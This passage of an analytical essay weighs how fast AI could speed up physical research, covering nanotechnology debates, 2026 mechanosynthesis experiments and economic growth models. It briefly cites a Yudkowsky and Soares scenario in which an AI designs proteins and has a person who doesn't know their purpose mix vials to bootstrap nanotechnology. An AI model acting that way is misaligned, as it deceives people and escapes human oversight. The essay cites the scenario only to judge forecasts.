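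titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, replies that most of those bits say nothing about gravity. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a nanometre towards the other in ten seconds, and the slightest draught would move them much further. (titotal's own figure is ten times smaller, which only strengthens the point.) Henry Cavendish measured this kind of force in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance and a case to keep out the air. titotal also reveals that the essay's picture of an apple came from a computer animation whose code included no general relativity, so an AI that inferred the theory from it would have been wrong about the apple's world.

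Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would be considering the theory. That is easier to believe, but a theory isn't much use until somebody can tell whether it's true.

Theory did suffice for general relativity, given the right data. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's laws predict. Einstein's finished theory gave the right amount in 1915 without any adjustable numbers. It also predicted that the sun would bend starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice what he had predicted in 1911. He had corrected his mistake by reasoning, four years before astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that careful physicists didn't need to wait for the eclipse, but those physicists still needed many decades of telescope measurements of Mercury.

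Physicists have known the basic equations for electrons in solids since the 1920s, but nobody used them to predict that certain copper oxides would superconduct (conduct electricity without resistance) at unusually high temperatures. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered the first one by experiment in 1986. Despite forty years of further data, theorists still disagree about how these materials work, because they can't solve the equations for so many interacting electrons. A far better thinker might find a shortcut, though nobody knows whether one exists.

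### Where simulation falls short

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he says "not much" would happen the day after a superhuman AI appeared. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age by reading the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He expects people to simulate cells eventually, but says they will still have to check the simulations against real cells, which will take as long as the cells' own processes do.

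Simulations are also limited, most obviously by the computing they require. An exact description of *n* interacting quantum particles, each with two possible states, takes 2^*n* numbers, which for 300 particles is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. Chemists therefore use approximations. With one of the most trusted, ten times as many atoms require about ten million times as much computing. Density functional theory, the method behind GNoME's crystals, needs far less computing but is less accurate, and at room temperature an error of only 0.06 electronvolts in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed tenfold.

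Chaotic systems set another limit. If errors double every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times as precisely extends a useful forecast by only ten days.

A simulation also needs measured values, such as how fast an enzyme breaks down a drug in a particular patient's liver. If nobody has measured that rate and it is too hard to calculate from physics, the simulation will give a wrong answer however fast the computer is.

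These limits are less severe for engineers than for biologists, because engineers can choose what to build. An engineer who can't calculate exactly how the wind will swirl round a bridge can use thicker girders, but a doctor has to treat the body the patient has, however hard it is to simulate. Kelly's argument is therefore strongest for medicine and for what could happen in the first days or weeks. It is weaker over several years, because researchers can use a simulation for new cases once it has passed enough tests. Biologists already use AlphaFold this way, although it first had to be trained on protein structures measured over decades.

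### Drexler's proposal

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed atomically precise manufacturing in the 1980s and worked it out in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). Chemists normally mix molecules and let them collide at random. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, compares this to making Lego models by shaking a bag of bricks. In positional assembly, a tiny machine would instead hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, so that a bond forms only there. Drexler calls this mechanosynthesis.

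Drexler imagines desktop "nanofactories" that would turn simple molecules into finished objects by following a data file, as a 3D printer does, according to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. They could also make more nanofactories. This ability is essential because atoms are so small that a useful factory needs enormous numbers of arms working at once. Drexler expects each arm to perform about a million steps a second. If each step added one carbon atom, a single arm would need about 1.6 million years to make a milligram of material.

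*Nanosystems* relies on the engineer's freedom to choose what to design. Drexler designed stiff parts with strong bonds, such as a gear of about 3,500 atoms, partly because he could analyse them with the methods of the time. His mechanical computer used sliding diamond rods for the same reason.

Calculations like these can show that a machine is physically possible, but not how to build it or how long that will take. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that every book ever written would fit in a speck of dust if each bit took 100 atoms. Today's memory cards still store data thousands of times less densely than that, by Yudkowsky and Soares's figures.

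### The argument with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers were impossible. He said a machine would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would be too fat to fit, because they are made of atoms themselves, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

*Chemical & Engineering News* printed their final exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the machines in cells that make proteins) already guide reactions precisely without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, and so can't make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler countered that his factories would contain no enzymes,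 and that holding molecules in the right position would prevent most unwanted reactions. In the last letter, Smalley said that without something like an enzyme, pushing two molecules together would usually cause the wrong reaction. He expected very few reactions to work reliably. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reproduces a June 2004 letter in which Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water.

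A committee of the US National Academies reviewed atomically precise manufacturing in its 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of such systems, or the best way to develop them. It didn't call the technology impossible, and it recommended funding experiments that could test the theory. These conclusions seem fair given the evidence at the time, because hardly anyone had tried the reactions both men were arguing about.

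### What laboratories had done by late 2026

A practical detail can stop an experiment even when the calculations are good, as happened in an early attempt. In the 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led theoretical work on tools that would place pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. Philip Moriarty's laboratory at the University of Nottingham started experiments in 2008. After ten months it had only a few blurred images, because the probe was difficult to repair after touching something as hard as diamond. The group then switched to silicon.

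Eighteen years later, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, placed pairs of carbon atoms on silicon. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures a tiny current between them. CBN turns this round. It scatters tall "tool" molecules over one silicon surface and lowers a flat silicon chip, the workpiece, over one of them. The company had already used this arrangement to remove chosen hydrogen atoms, as Somewhereville's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) describes. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports how it then added carbon:

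1. The team uses a voltage to remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves two reactive spots.
2. Another voltage knocks a protective iodine atom off the tool, exposing a pair of carbon atoms.
3. With the voltage off, the team brings the chip closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonds to it.
4. When the chip moves away, the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks, and the carbon stays on the chip.

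The team placed nine pairs in an X shape and built chains of four carbon atoms. Individual steps worked 84 to 97 per cent of the time. Four steps in sequence left two such chains side by side, and their success rates multiply to about 70 per cent.

These results answer part of Smalley's objection, since the reactions happened at chosen places in a vacuum, without water or enzymes. His doubt about the number of reliable reactions remains, because CBN has shown only a few: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and adding carbon pairs to silicon or to other carbon.

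A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), gives a small test of how well theory can guide this work. On bare silicon, the tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. The two bonds most likely to break had calculated strengths of 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts, too close to predict which would break. The team then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which raised the first bond's strength to 5.488. They expected the tool to keep its carbon and pull a silicon atom out of the surface instead, and it did so in all 163 attempts. The team had also shortened the molecule's legs, so the atom replacement may not fully explain the change. Still, the calculations were useful when the difference was large and nearly useless when it was small, which supports Drexler's habit of designing with wide margins.

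The results are very far from a nanofactory. At two carbon atoms per step, a gear of 3,500 atoms would take 1,750 steps. To have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, the team could fail at most about once in 2,500 steps, but its basic step currently fails about once in 15. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. Repairing mistakes would help, and Blue and colleagues did remove some stray silicon atoms.

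The team placed the carbon at 4 degrees above absolute zero, although removing silicon also worked at 77 degrees. It identified the products by comparing images with simulations, and the images alone can't show every detail of the bonds. The work had not been peer reviewed as of June (Future Timeline, 2026). Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors, and Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* links the experiments to their two decades of theory. So the theory was useful, but they still had to wait for suitable instruments.

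DNA and proteins can form much larger structures because they assemble themselves. In DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, a couple of hundred short strands fold a long one into a planned shape about 100 nanometres across. By 2010, Nadrian Seeman's group had built a DNA "walker" that collected gold particles from three stations, and in 2018 a group in Munich used electric fields to steer a DNA arm. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), a digest of uneven reliability, lists faster folding methods and designs for structures 1,000 nanometres wide among this year's results. DNA and protein structures are much softer than diamond, and chemists can't yet use them to build arbitrary objects atom by atom.

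Designed proteins are the best evidence that AI can reduce the number of experiments. In 2023 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported that 19 per cent of the binding proteins designed with its RFdiffusion program worked in the laboratory, roughly a hundred times the rate of its older method. But a binding protein only has to stick to its target, which is much easier than building something. The group has also designed proteins that assemble into an axle and a ring, though without a motor to drive them.

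### Early or last?

Yudkowsky and Soares think nanotechnology could come early. Algae already use sunlight to copy themselves in less than a day, and ribosomes can make almost any protein from instructions. Proteins help build harder materials such as bone and wood. An AI could therefore design proteins, order them from a laboratory, use them to make more precise tools, and repeat this until it no longer needed proteins. In *That Alien Message* this takes three days, with some help from a person who mixes the vials without knowing their purpose. Kelly quotes a similar scenario, with delivery by courier, as an example of thinkism.

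The idea of starting with proteins dates back at least to 1986, when Drexler opened the first chapter of *Engines of Creation* with a quotation that calls protein engineering the first major step towards molecular engineering. In his exchange with Smalley, he proposed building molecular machines that work in liquid, then using them to gain better control in stages. But he described this as a large, coordinated engineering project.

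Whether the work takes days or decades depends mostly on how many rounds must be done in sequence. In the table, each round is assumed to take either three weeks, which is reasonable if the DNA is ordered from a supplier, or three days, which would need a very fast automated laboratory.

| Rounds in sequence | Three weeks each | Three days each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 weeks | 9 days |
| 30 | 1.7 years | 3 months |
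| 300 | 17 years | 2.5 years |

Yudkowsky and Soares "don't expect the experimentation and testing phase has to be all that long", which they call their best guess. They therefore assume something like the top row, and also that soft proteins can make the first stiff tools, which nobody has demonstrated. Past experiments with diamond and silicon suggest that more rounds would be needed, though people designed those experiments slowly and with little money.

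Forethought puts nanotechnology last, after AI-directed human labour and robot factories. It reasons mainly that manufacturers would turn to ever smaller machines once larger ones couldn't multiply any faster, and that some research may have to wait for more physical infrastructure. This order assumes that AI can't develop nanotechnology with roughly the laboratories that already exist. But Forethought also says AI might develop it quickly without an industrial explosion first.

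The first working nanofactory would be tiny, and the CBN experiments took place in one company's laboratory. More factories would supply more microscopes and robots, but these alone wouldn't provide a reliable set of reactions or a way to repair errors. So nanotechnology could well arrive before robot factories transform the economy, but it could still take years of experiments. A larger industrial base would matter much more if the reactions turn out to need thousands of different tools, each with its own synthesis and tests.

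## How much compression do optimists and sceptics expect outside digital fields?

Nobody knows how many rounds of experiments nanotechnology would need, so forecasts of its arrival range from days to decades. For physical research as a whole, optimists expect roughly ten times the usual pace within a few years of AI matching human researchers. Sceptics expect less, but their reasons vary, and some mainly expect the acceleration to start later.

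### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI will probably produce as much technological progress in less than ten years as people would make in 100 years at the recent pace. If progress since 1925 had been ten times as fast, people would have landed on the Moon in mid-1929.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start their argument with the growth of AI research effort. They estimate that the same computing power can run about ten times as many AI researchers each year as the year before, and that the computing power for running them grows 2.5-fold a year. AI research effort therefore grows 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. AI's contribution starts small, but once it equals the human one, total research effort grows at nearly AI's rate.

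The conservative scenario for the following decade assumes that the largest training runs stop growing, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running AI doubles every year. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive scenario, it grows a hundred-trillion-fold.

Technology would advance much less than that, because researchers duplicate one another's work and tend to make the easy discoveries first. MacAskill and Moorhouse include both effects by using a standard equation from growth economics:

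growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^0.75 × *A*^(−2.4)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means that 100 times the effort gives only about 32 times the growth rate. The exponent −2.4 means that each time the level of technology doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes about nine times as much effort.

For progress to go ten times as fast, research effort first has to rise 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It then has to grow by 40 per cent a year because discoveries keep getting harder. After ten years it would be about 620 times its original level, far below the ten million times in the conservative scenario. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a ten-million-fold increase would bring more than 300 years of progress in the decade, though solving the equation directly gives about 280.

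### What if laboratories don't grow?

The equation so far treats research as pure thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore split research effort into thinking, with a weight of 70 per cent, and physical labour and equipment, with 30 per cent. If the physical part doesn't grow at all, the same calculation requires about 7,400 times as much thinking instead of 620. They allow for 10,000, which their conservative scenario still exceeds a thousandfold. (Their text says ten billion where their table says ten million, but the smaller figure is enough.)

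Part of that margin depends on factories, since the scenario includes a thousandfold increase in the computing power for running AI. Without that increase, research effort would grow only about 10,000-fold, barely enough to meet the requirement.

The kind of average matters far more. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a geometric mean, which in Jones's terms means a bottleneck parameter θ of zero. Enough extra thinking can then make up for any shortage of experiments. If θ is below zero, progress has a ceiling. The table applies MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation and weights, with laboratories fixed at today's size. The first row uses the ten-million-fold increase, and the others assume unlimited thinking from the first day.

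| θ | Years of progress in a decade |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 170 |
| −0.2 | at most 110 |
| −0.5 | at most 35 |
| −1 | at most 18 |

So without bigger laboratories, achieving a century of progress in a decade requires a θ of about −0.2 or higher. Jones usually assumes −1, though his evidence comes from human teams and may not apply to AI.

Laboratories would presumably grow too. With θ at −1 and unlimited thinking, they would have to double in size about every 13 months to produce a century of progress in the decade. That is close to Binder's estimate of how fast a fully automated economy would grow, so the optimistic forecast may depend on robots as much as on automated researchers.

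In a footnote that credits Philip Trammell, MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the possibility that extra researchers increasingly have to wait for experiments that must run in sequence. The rate of progress would then rise only with the logarithm of effort. If effort grew steadily to ten million times its starting level over a decade, progress would be about 13 times as fast by the end, but only about seven times as fast on average. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade then "no longer seems clear", especially since this version leaves out the growing difficulty of making discoveries.

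MacAskill and Moorhouse make three other replies to the worry about experiments. The first is that fast fields can make up for slow ones, so the world could make a century of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. This may defend their claim about overall progress, but it doesn't show that medicine would speed up. They themselves expect less explosive progress wherever experiments are slow or expensive.

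The second reply, which matters more for physical fields, is that AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work designing the best experiments, and could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. The third is that developers can train AI specifically for research, while human brains evolved for other purposes.

Recent evidence on the second reply is mixed. Better organisation could have removed much of the waiting in the laboratory that GPT-5 directed. But GNoME's crystals and the deep-learning models of cells show that predictions can still be poor substitutes for experiments.

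### Amodei's forecast for biology

Amodei expects 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of what he calls "powerful AI". He applies the same forecast to neuroscience, but thinks uploading a human mind would probably take longer.

He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR or new kinds of microscope. He guesses that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for several reasons:

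- The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than long experiments.
- Many could have come years earlier, as CRISPR's long delay suggests.
- They often come from small projects that few people thought promising.
- Most don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on many at once.

The long delays are good evidence that cleverer researchers would have helped. The repeated successes are weaker evidence, because a scientist who has made one major discovery finds it easier to get money, equipment and good students. Successful ideas also look more obvious in hindsight than they did at the time, among all the ideas that failed.

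The forecast also requires the rest of biology to keep up with the major discoveries. If those discoveries account for half of all progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace, biology advances 5.5 times as fast, which is still 55 years of progress in ten. Amodei expects most of the other progress to follow from the discoveries, but this can happen slowly, as it did with treatments based on CRISPR.

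Clinical trials haven't yet become much faster, even for the AI-designed drug rentosertib. This doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, because the period it covers starts only when AI can do nearly everything a biologist does from a computer.

A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion, thinks Amodei is too cautious because he seems to assume that AI will stop improving soon after it passes the best humans. Amodei writes in a footnote that AI will probably help to build better AI, but that additional intelligence will bring diminishing returns.

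### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change most fields over decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides this process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and finally organisations, social norms and laws change so that people can make full use of them.

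Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same project, argues that adoption also limits the speed of innovation because AI now has to learn by doing. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, developers can make a medical system reliable only by putting it into use, finding out where it fails and improving it, and hospitals can't safely do that quickly.

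According to Prospect, their examples include AI tools for predicting sepsis, which often failed in real hospitals, and self-driving cars, which took far longer than expected because roads produce so many unusual situations. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that firms need time to build products, change how people work and deal with regulation.

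Software gives the sceptics some support, since AI has raised coding activity far more than releases even without strict safety rules. But research organisations can adopt AI quickly when they want to, as OpenAI has done with its agents.

Slow adoption also delays a technology's arrival less than its wide use. One laboratory that uses AI well can demonstrate a new battery, even if most laboratories are years behind. A new drug is different, because doctors have to give it to patients before anyone knows whether it works.

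AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the prediction that people will be cautious with AI in high-risk work. Its example is a social network that released an untested update to its chatbot, which then called itself "MechaHitler". The episode shows that a company can skip basic checks when nothing stops it. It is weak evidence about drugs, which companies can't sell without a regulator's approval.

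Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that progress will stop, and they say they don't know what will come after the period they describe. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they also found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them supporters, since one model is little evidence of how quickly people will put AI to use.

### Automating everything else

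Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for Epoch AI in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work rather than research. Research is a small part of the economy, and growth also comes from more equipment, better management and practical experience. Their main premise is that an AI able to do all of a researcher's job could do most other jobs too, so broad automation should be well under way before research is fully automated.

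They expect growth to accelerate enormously once AI can do most work, because an economy could then add workers as fast as it can build machines. Physical research would then have more laboratories and technicians as well as more ideas, which it seems to need, judging by the table above.

So far, AI has advanced faster in research than in physical work, where humanoid robots are still mostly slower than people. But its research gains are mostly in digital fields, so they don't show that automated research can transform physical fields without automated labour.

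Optimists can also reply that a small share of spending can have a large effect. A vaccine can benefit millions of people who never paid for the research. Erdil and Barnett may well be right about where companies will earn most of their money from AI, but that wouldn't rule out MacAskill and Moorhouse's view of how soon new technologies will appear.

### When slow sectors dominate

The American economist William Baumol argued in 1967 that when some parts of an economy improve much faster than others, the slow parts end up taking most of its labour and spending. Suppose 50 workers produce software and 50 provide nursing care, and people always want equal amounts of both. Each worker produces one unit, so the economy makes 50 units of each.

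If the software half of the economy becomes ten times as productive, nine workers can make about 91 units of software while the other 91 provide 91 units of care. Output rises only 1.8-fold, and it couldn't more than double even if software workers were infinitely productive.

Farming followed this pattern. It employed about two in five American workers in 1900 and is now less than 1 per cent of the economy, so another tenfold improvement would add little to total output. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the same reasoning to AI in 2019, arguing that if machines can't do some essential tasks, those tasks come to determine how fast the economy grows. But their models also allow explosive growth if machines take over every task.

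The argument requires some sectors to keep improving slowly and people to keep needing what those sectors provide. Farming is strong evidence that fast-improving sectors can shrink, but it can't show whether nursing and construction will still improve slowly once robots are cheap.

Jones combines this with his model of individual fields to describe a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each research field and slow fields hold back the economy. Suppose half of all fields go ten times as fast and the rest only 1.2 times. The arithmetic mean of the speedups is 5.6, but the harmonic mean, which Jones considers more realistic, is 2.1. If the fast fields went 100 times as fast instead, the harmonic mean would rise only to 2.4.

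Health has a similar problem, he notes, because people depend on many organs at once. Someone who survives cancer can still die of heart disease or dementia. Greatly extending life therefore requires progress against many diseases, including those with the slowest trials.

Jones concludes that speedups of 1.2 or 1.5 times may be much more feasible than tenfold ones, and would still make an enormous difference over a century. However, the second bottleneck limits living standards rather than research itself, so chemists could invent batteries ten times as fast even if slow progress in housing and health care kept most people from becoming much richer.

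This explains part of his disagreement with MacAskill and Moorhouse, who use something closer to an ordinary average when they say that fast fields can make up for slow ones. That approach makes sense for counting new inventions, including dangerous ones, but less so for total productivity, and they acknowledge in a footnote that fast-improving sectors can shrink. Yet their equation measures technology by total productivity, so it may overstate progress if AI greatly widens the gaps between fields.

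### Little compression or a later start

| Who | Expectation outside digital fields | Little or later? |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Large but uneven, perhaps after a lag of a few years | Possibly later, then large |
| Amodei | About tenfold in biology | Slower at first, then large |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradual change over decades | Later and slower, with no fixed limit |
| Erdil and Barnett | Large once AI can do most jobs | Later |
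| Economists following Baumol | Small gains overall while essential sectors stay slow | Little, unless automation reaches those sectors |
| Jones | Modest unless AI takes over most research tasks | Little until then |

None of these sceptics rules out large compression entirely. Jones expects the least, but even his model allows a tenfold acceleration if AI takes over enough tasks.

AI researchers also tend to expect a later start. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimates were a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty years. These estimates had hardly changed since 2016 despite great progress in AI, so they may reflect general intuitions more than evidence.

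The first few years of data may not show whether an effect is small or just late. Suppose one physical field immediately starts moving 1.5 times as fast, while another sees no change for five years and then moves ten times as fast. After five years, the first has made 7.5 years of progress at the old pace and the second has made five. After ten years, the first has made 15 and the second 55. Slow drug trials in 2026 are compatible with either a small effect or a late one.

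### What researchers could measure

MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) describes its research group as "cautiously ambivalent" about the most ambitious forecasts. Several measurements could help to settle the disagreement:

- **How well thinking replaces experiments.** If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right to use a geometric mean, the physical share of research budgets should stay near 30 per cent as thinking gets cheaper. If θ is well below zero, it should rise. An automated laboratory could also test this directly by giving AI ten times as much computing power to choose experiments, keeping the number of experiments fixed and comparing the results.
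- **Rounds per success.** Laboratories could give successive AI models the same kind of problem and count how many rounds of experiments each needs. A steep fall would support the optimists even if each round took as long as before.
- **Major discoveries in biology.** Amodei's estimate of about one a year should rise to about ten. Biologists would have to agree in advance on what counts, because almost any new method can look important in its first year.
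- **Time to routine use.** Narayanan and Kapoor's view predicts long delays between a working AI system and its regular use in high-risk jobs. Researchers could track these delays, along with the share of working hours in which people use AI, which Narayanan includes in his slides.
- **Growth of physical capacity.** Erdil and Barnett's view makes the supply of robots and automated laboratories especially important. Researchers could measure how quickly it doubles, counting only machines that do useful work.
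- **The slowest fields.** Jones's double bottleneck makes the pace of the slowest important fields a better guide to living standards than the average. In medicine, the clearest measure is the time from first human trial to approval, which would have to fall well below ten years.

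## Do the bottlenecks fix an order of arrivals?

A field with few physical bottlenecks should speed up most, but its technologies won't necessarily arrive first, because some of them have much further to go. For example, at today's pace, a hypothetical piece of software might arrive in 40 years, a battery in 30 and a drug in 12. If AI made all the thinking 100 times as fast but left the physical steps unchanged, Amdahl's law would give the new arrival dates.

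| Technology | Years left at today's pace | Physical share | Physical waiting left | New arrival | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40 | 2% | 0.8 years | 1.2 years | 34× |
| Battery | 30 | 20% | 6 years | 6.2 years | 4.8× |
| Drug | 12 | 50% | 6 years | 6.1 years | 2× |

The software goes from arriving last to arriving first. Development of the battery speeds up more than twice as much as development of the drug, but the battery arrives about two months after the drug.

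As thinking time approaches zero, the technologies arrive in order of how much physical waiting they have left, not how much total work. The order starts to change well before then. The software overtakes the battery once thinking is about three times as fast as today, and overtakes the drug once it is about 6.4 times as fast.

The software's lead is fairly safe, since its physical steps would have to take seven times as long as expected for the drug to arrive first. But if the battery's physical steps took just 5 per cent less time than expected, it would arrive before the drug. So the rule gives a reliable order only for technologies whose waiting times differ a lot.

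A gradual speed-up keeps the same order but spreads out the dates. Suppose the speed of thinking starts at today's level and doubles every year, with thinking and waiting evenly mixed throughout each project. The software then arrives after 5.3 years, the drug after 7 and the battery after 8.3. The battery falls behind because it has more thinking left to do in the early years, when thinking is still slow.

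The order can also matter for safety. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. In a mostly digital area such as computer security, attack and defence could both advance as fast as AI allows.

### Which waits can more capacity cut?

More robots, machines and staff can shorten the queue for an instrument or the time it takes to build a test plant, but they can't make a tumour grow faster. If more capacity could shorten five of the battery's six years of waiting but only one of the drug's, and cheap robots cut those years to a quarter of their length, the battery's wait would fall by 3.75 years and the drug's by 0.75 years.

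| | Battery arrives | Drug arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No robots | 6.2 years | 6.1 years |
| Robots available from the start | 2.5 years | 5.3 years |
| Robots available after three years | 4.3 years | 5.7 years |

With robots, the battery arrives clearly first instead of nearly tying, even if the robots come three years late. Among real technologies, robots would probably help brain mapping a great deal, since many microscopes can scan in parallel. Fusion would gain less, because robots could build reactors faster but couldn't speed up the tests of how reactor walls age. A drug against ageing might gain least, so cheap robots could move it towards the end of the list.

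Some waits could even get longer. Clinical trials need volunteers, and robots can't supply them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* warns that as AI gets better at matching treatments to particular patients, it could split patients into ever smaller groups. Each trial would then have fewer people to recruit from.

### Technologies that unlock others

A technology may also have to wait for another. If scanning a brain takes one year but requires a microscope that is five years away, the scan will be ready in six years at the earliest. Robots, chips and instruments strongly affect the order because many other technologies need them. When one technology can't be built without another, their order is certain. Often, though, there is a slower alternative, such as using more of the old microscopes.

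In *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, Liu and Ma use patent citations to trace how inventions in one sector help later ones in others. They argue that governments that care about long-term growth should spend more of their research money on the sectors at the centre of this network. Their incentive to do so is weaker if their country can benefit from foreign research, so they may underfund the technologies that would do most to advance others.

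A map like this could help identify the next technologies that will unlock others, but it can't predict when they will arrive. A citation shows that an inventor drew on earlier work, without showing how long the inventor had to wait for it or whether something else would have worked instead.

### Money, rules, parallel routes and surprises

Public priorities can make a technology arrive before others that were started earlier. Researchers began work on the malaria vaccine RTS,S in the 1980s, but the World Health Organization recommended it for wide use only in October 2021, ten months after the first COVID vaccines reached the public. Money was part of the reason, but the malaria parasite is also a much harder target than the coronavirus. Even so, nobody ranking vaccines by remaining work in 2019 would have put one for an unknown disease first.

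Regulators can change the order too. If they accepted a surrogate endpoint that let the invented drug's trial finish two years sooner, the drug would arrive after about four years, well before the battery. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* says that timelines in experimental fields depend on social and political choices that are hard to predict. It also says that the drugs due for approval by 2030 are already in the pipeline, so under current rules a new molecule would miss that date, however good it was.

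A goal with several independent routes tends to be reached sooner than the average time for any one of them. If four independent reactor designs are each equally likely to take any length of time from 4 to 12 years, each takes 8 years on average, but the first success comes after an average of 5.6 years. The gain is smaller if the designs share a problem, such as a wall material that fails in all of them.

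Surprises can also change the order. Copper-oxide superconductors had not been discovered in 1985, so few physicists then would have listed them among the next decade's technologies. A surprise can also remove an expected wait, as AlphaFold did for many protein structures.

### A model of feedback between fields

Technologies can improve one another in a loop. Better software helps engineers design better chips, which run better software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with many such loops, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. There is also an economic loop, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes "explosive", meaning it keeps accelerating, if all these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

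Suppose, for illustration, that a 10 per cent improvement in software leads to a 9 per cent improvement in chips, which leads to a further 10.8 per cent improvement in software. If the pattern repeats, each software gain is 1.08 times the previous one, so progress accelerates. If the second software gain were only 7 per cent, the gains would shrink each time round.

In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' model, growth becomes explosive once AI automates just 13 per cent of tasks in every sector, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of their research. Automating 8 per cent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research counts several times as much toward these thresholds as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, largely because returns to research have diminished more slowly in chips than elsewhere.

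These thresholds assume a θ of zero, so slow human tasks don't become bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but find that growth could still explode if AI took over new tasks quickly enough. Even above the threshold, growth might take many decades to become extreme. In one simple simulation without these bottlenecks, AI automates all software research and 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere, and output goes to infinity within six years, which suggests that the model stops applying by then.

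In the model, whether growth is explosive depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish, and the share of tasks that AI has automated. None of these is a waiting time, so the model doesn't imply an order of arrivals.

To predict dates, we also need to know how long each loop takes to complete, which Ord calls its generation time. The software and chip loop above would pass the same test for explosive growth whether it took three months or three years. If it took three months, it would run 24 times in six years, and the latest gain in software would be 63 per cent. If it took three years, it would run twice, and the latest gain would be less than 12 per cent.

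Estimates for AI's own inputs suggest that the fastest loop is also the least certain to keep accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the chance that each of three loops could sustain acceleration by itself:

- about 50 per cent for better software;
- about 65 per cent for better chip technology;
- about 80 per cent for producing more chips.

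Companies can also deploy better software much sooner than new chips. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says the feedback loops outside algorithms may take five to 20 years rather than a few months. So the likely order is software, then chip technology, then a much larger supply of chips. The gaps could be small if the software loop fades early.

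This order covers only what AI itself runs on, so it can't be used to predict whether a new battery would arrive before a new drug. Even for AI research, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a model with separate sectors for software, hardware and data as future work.

### How well have forecasters done?

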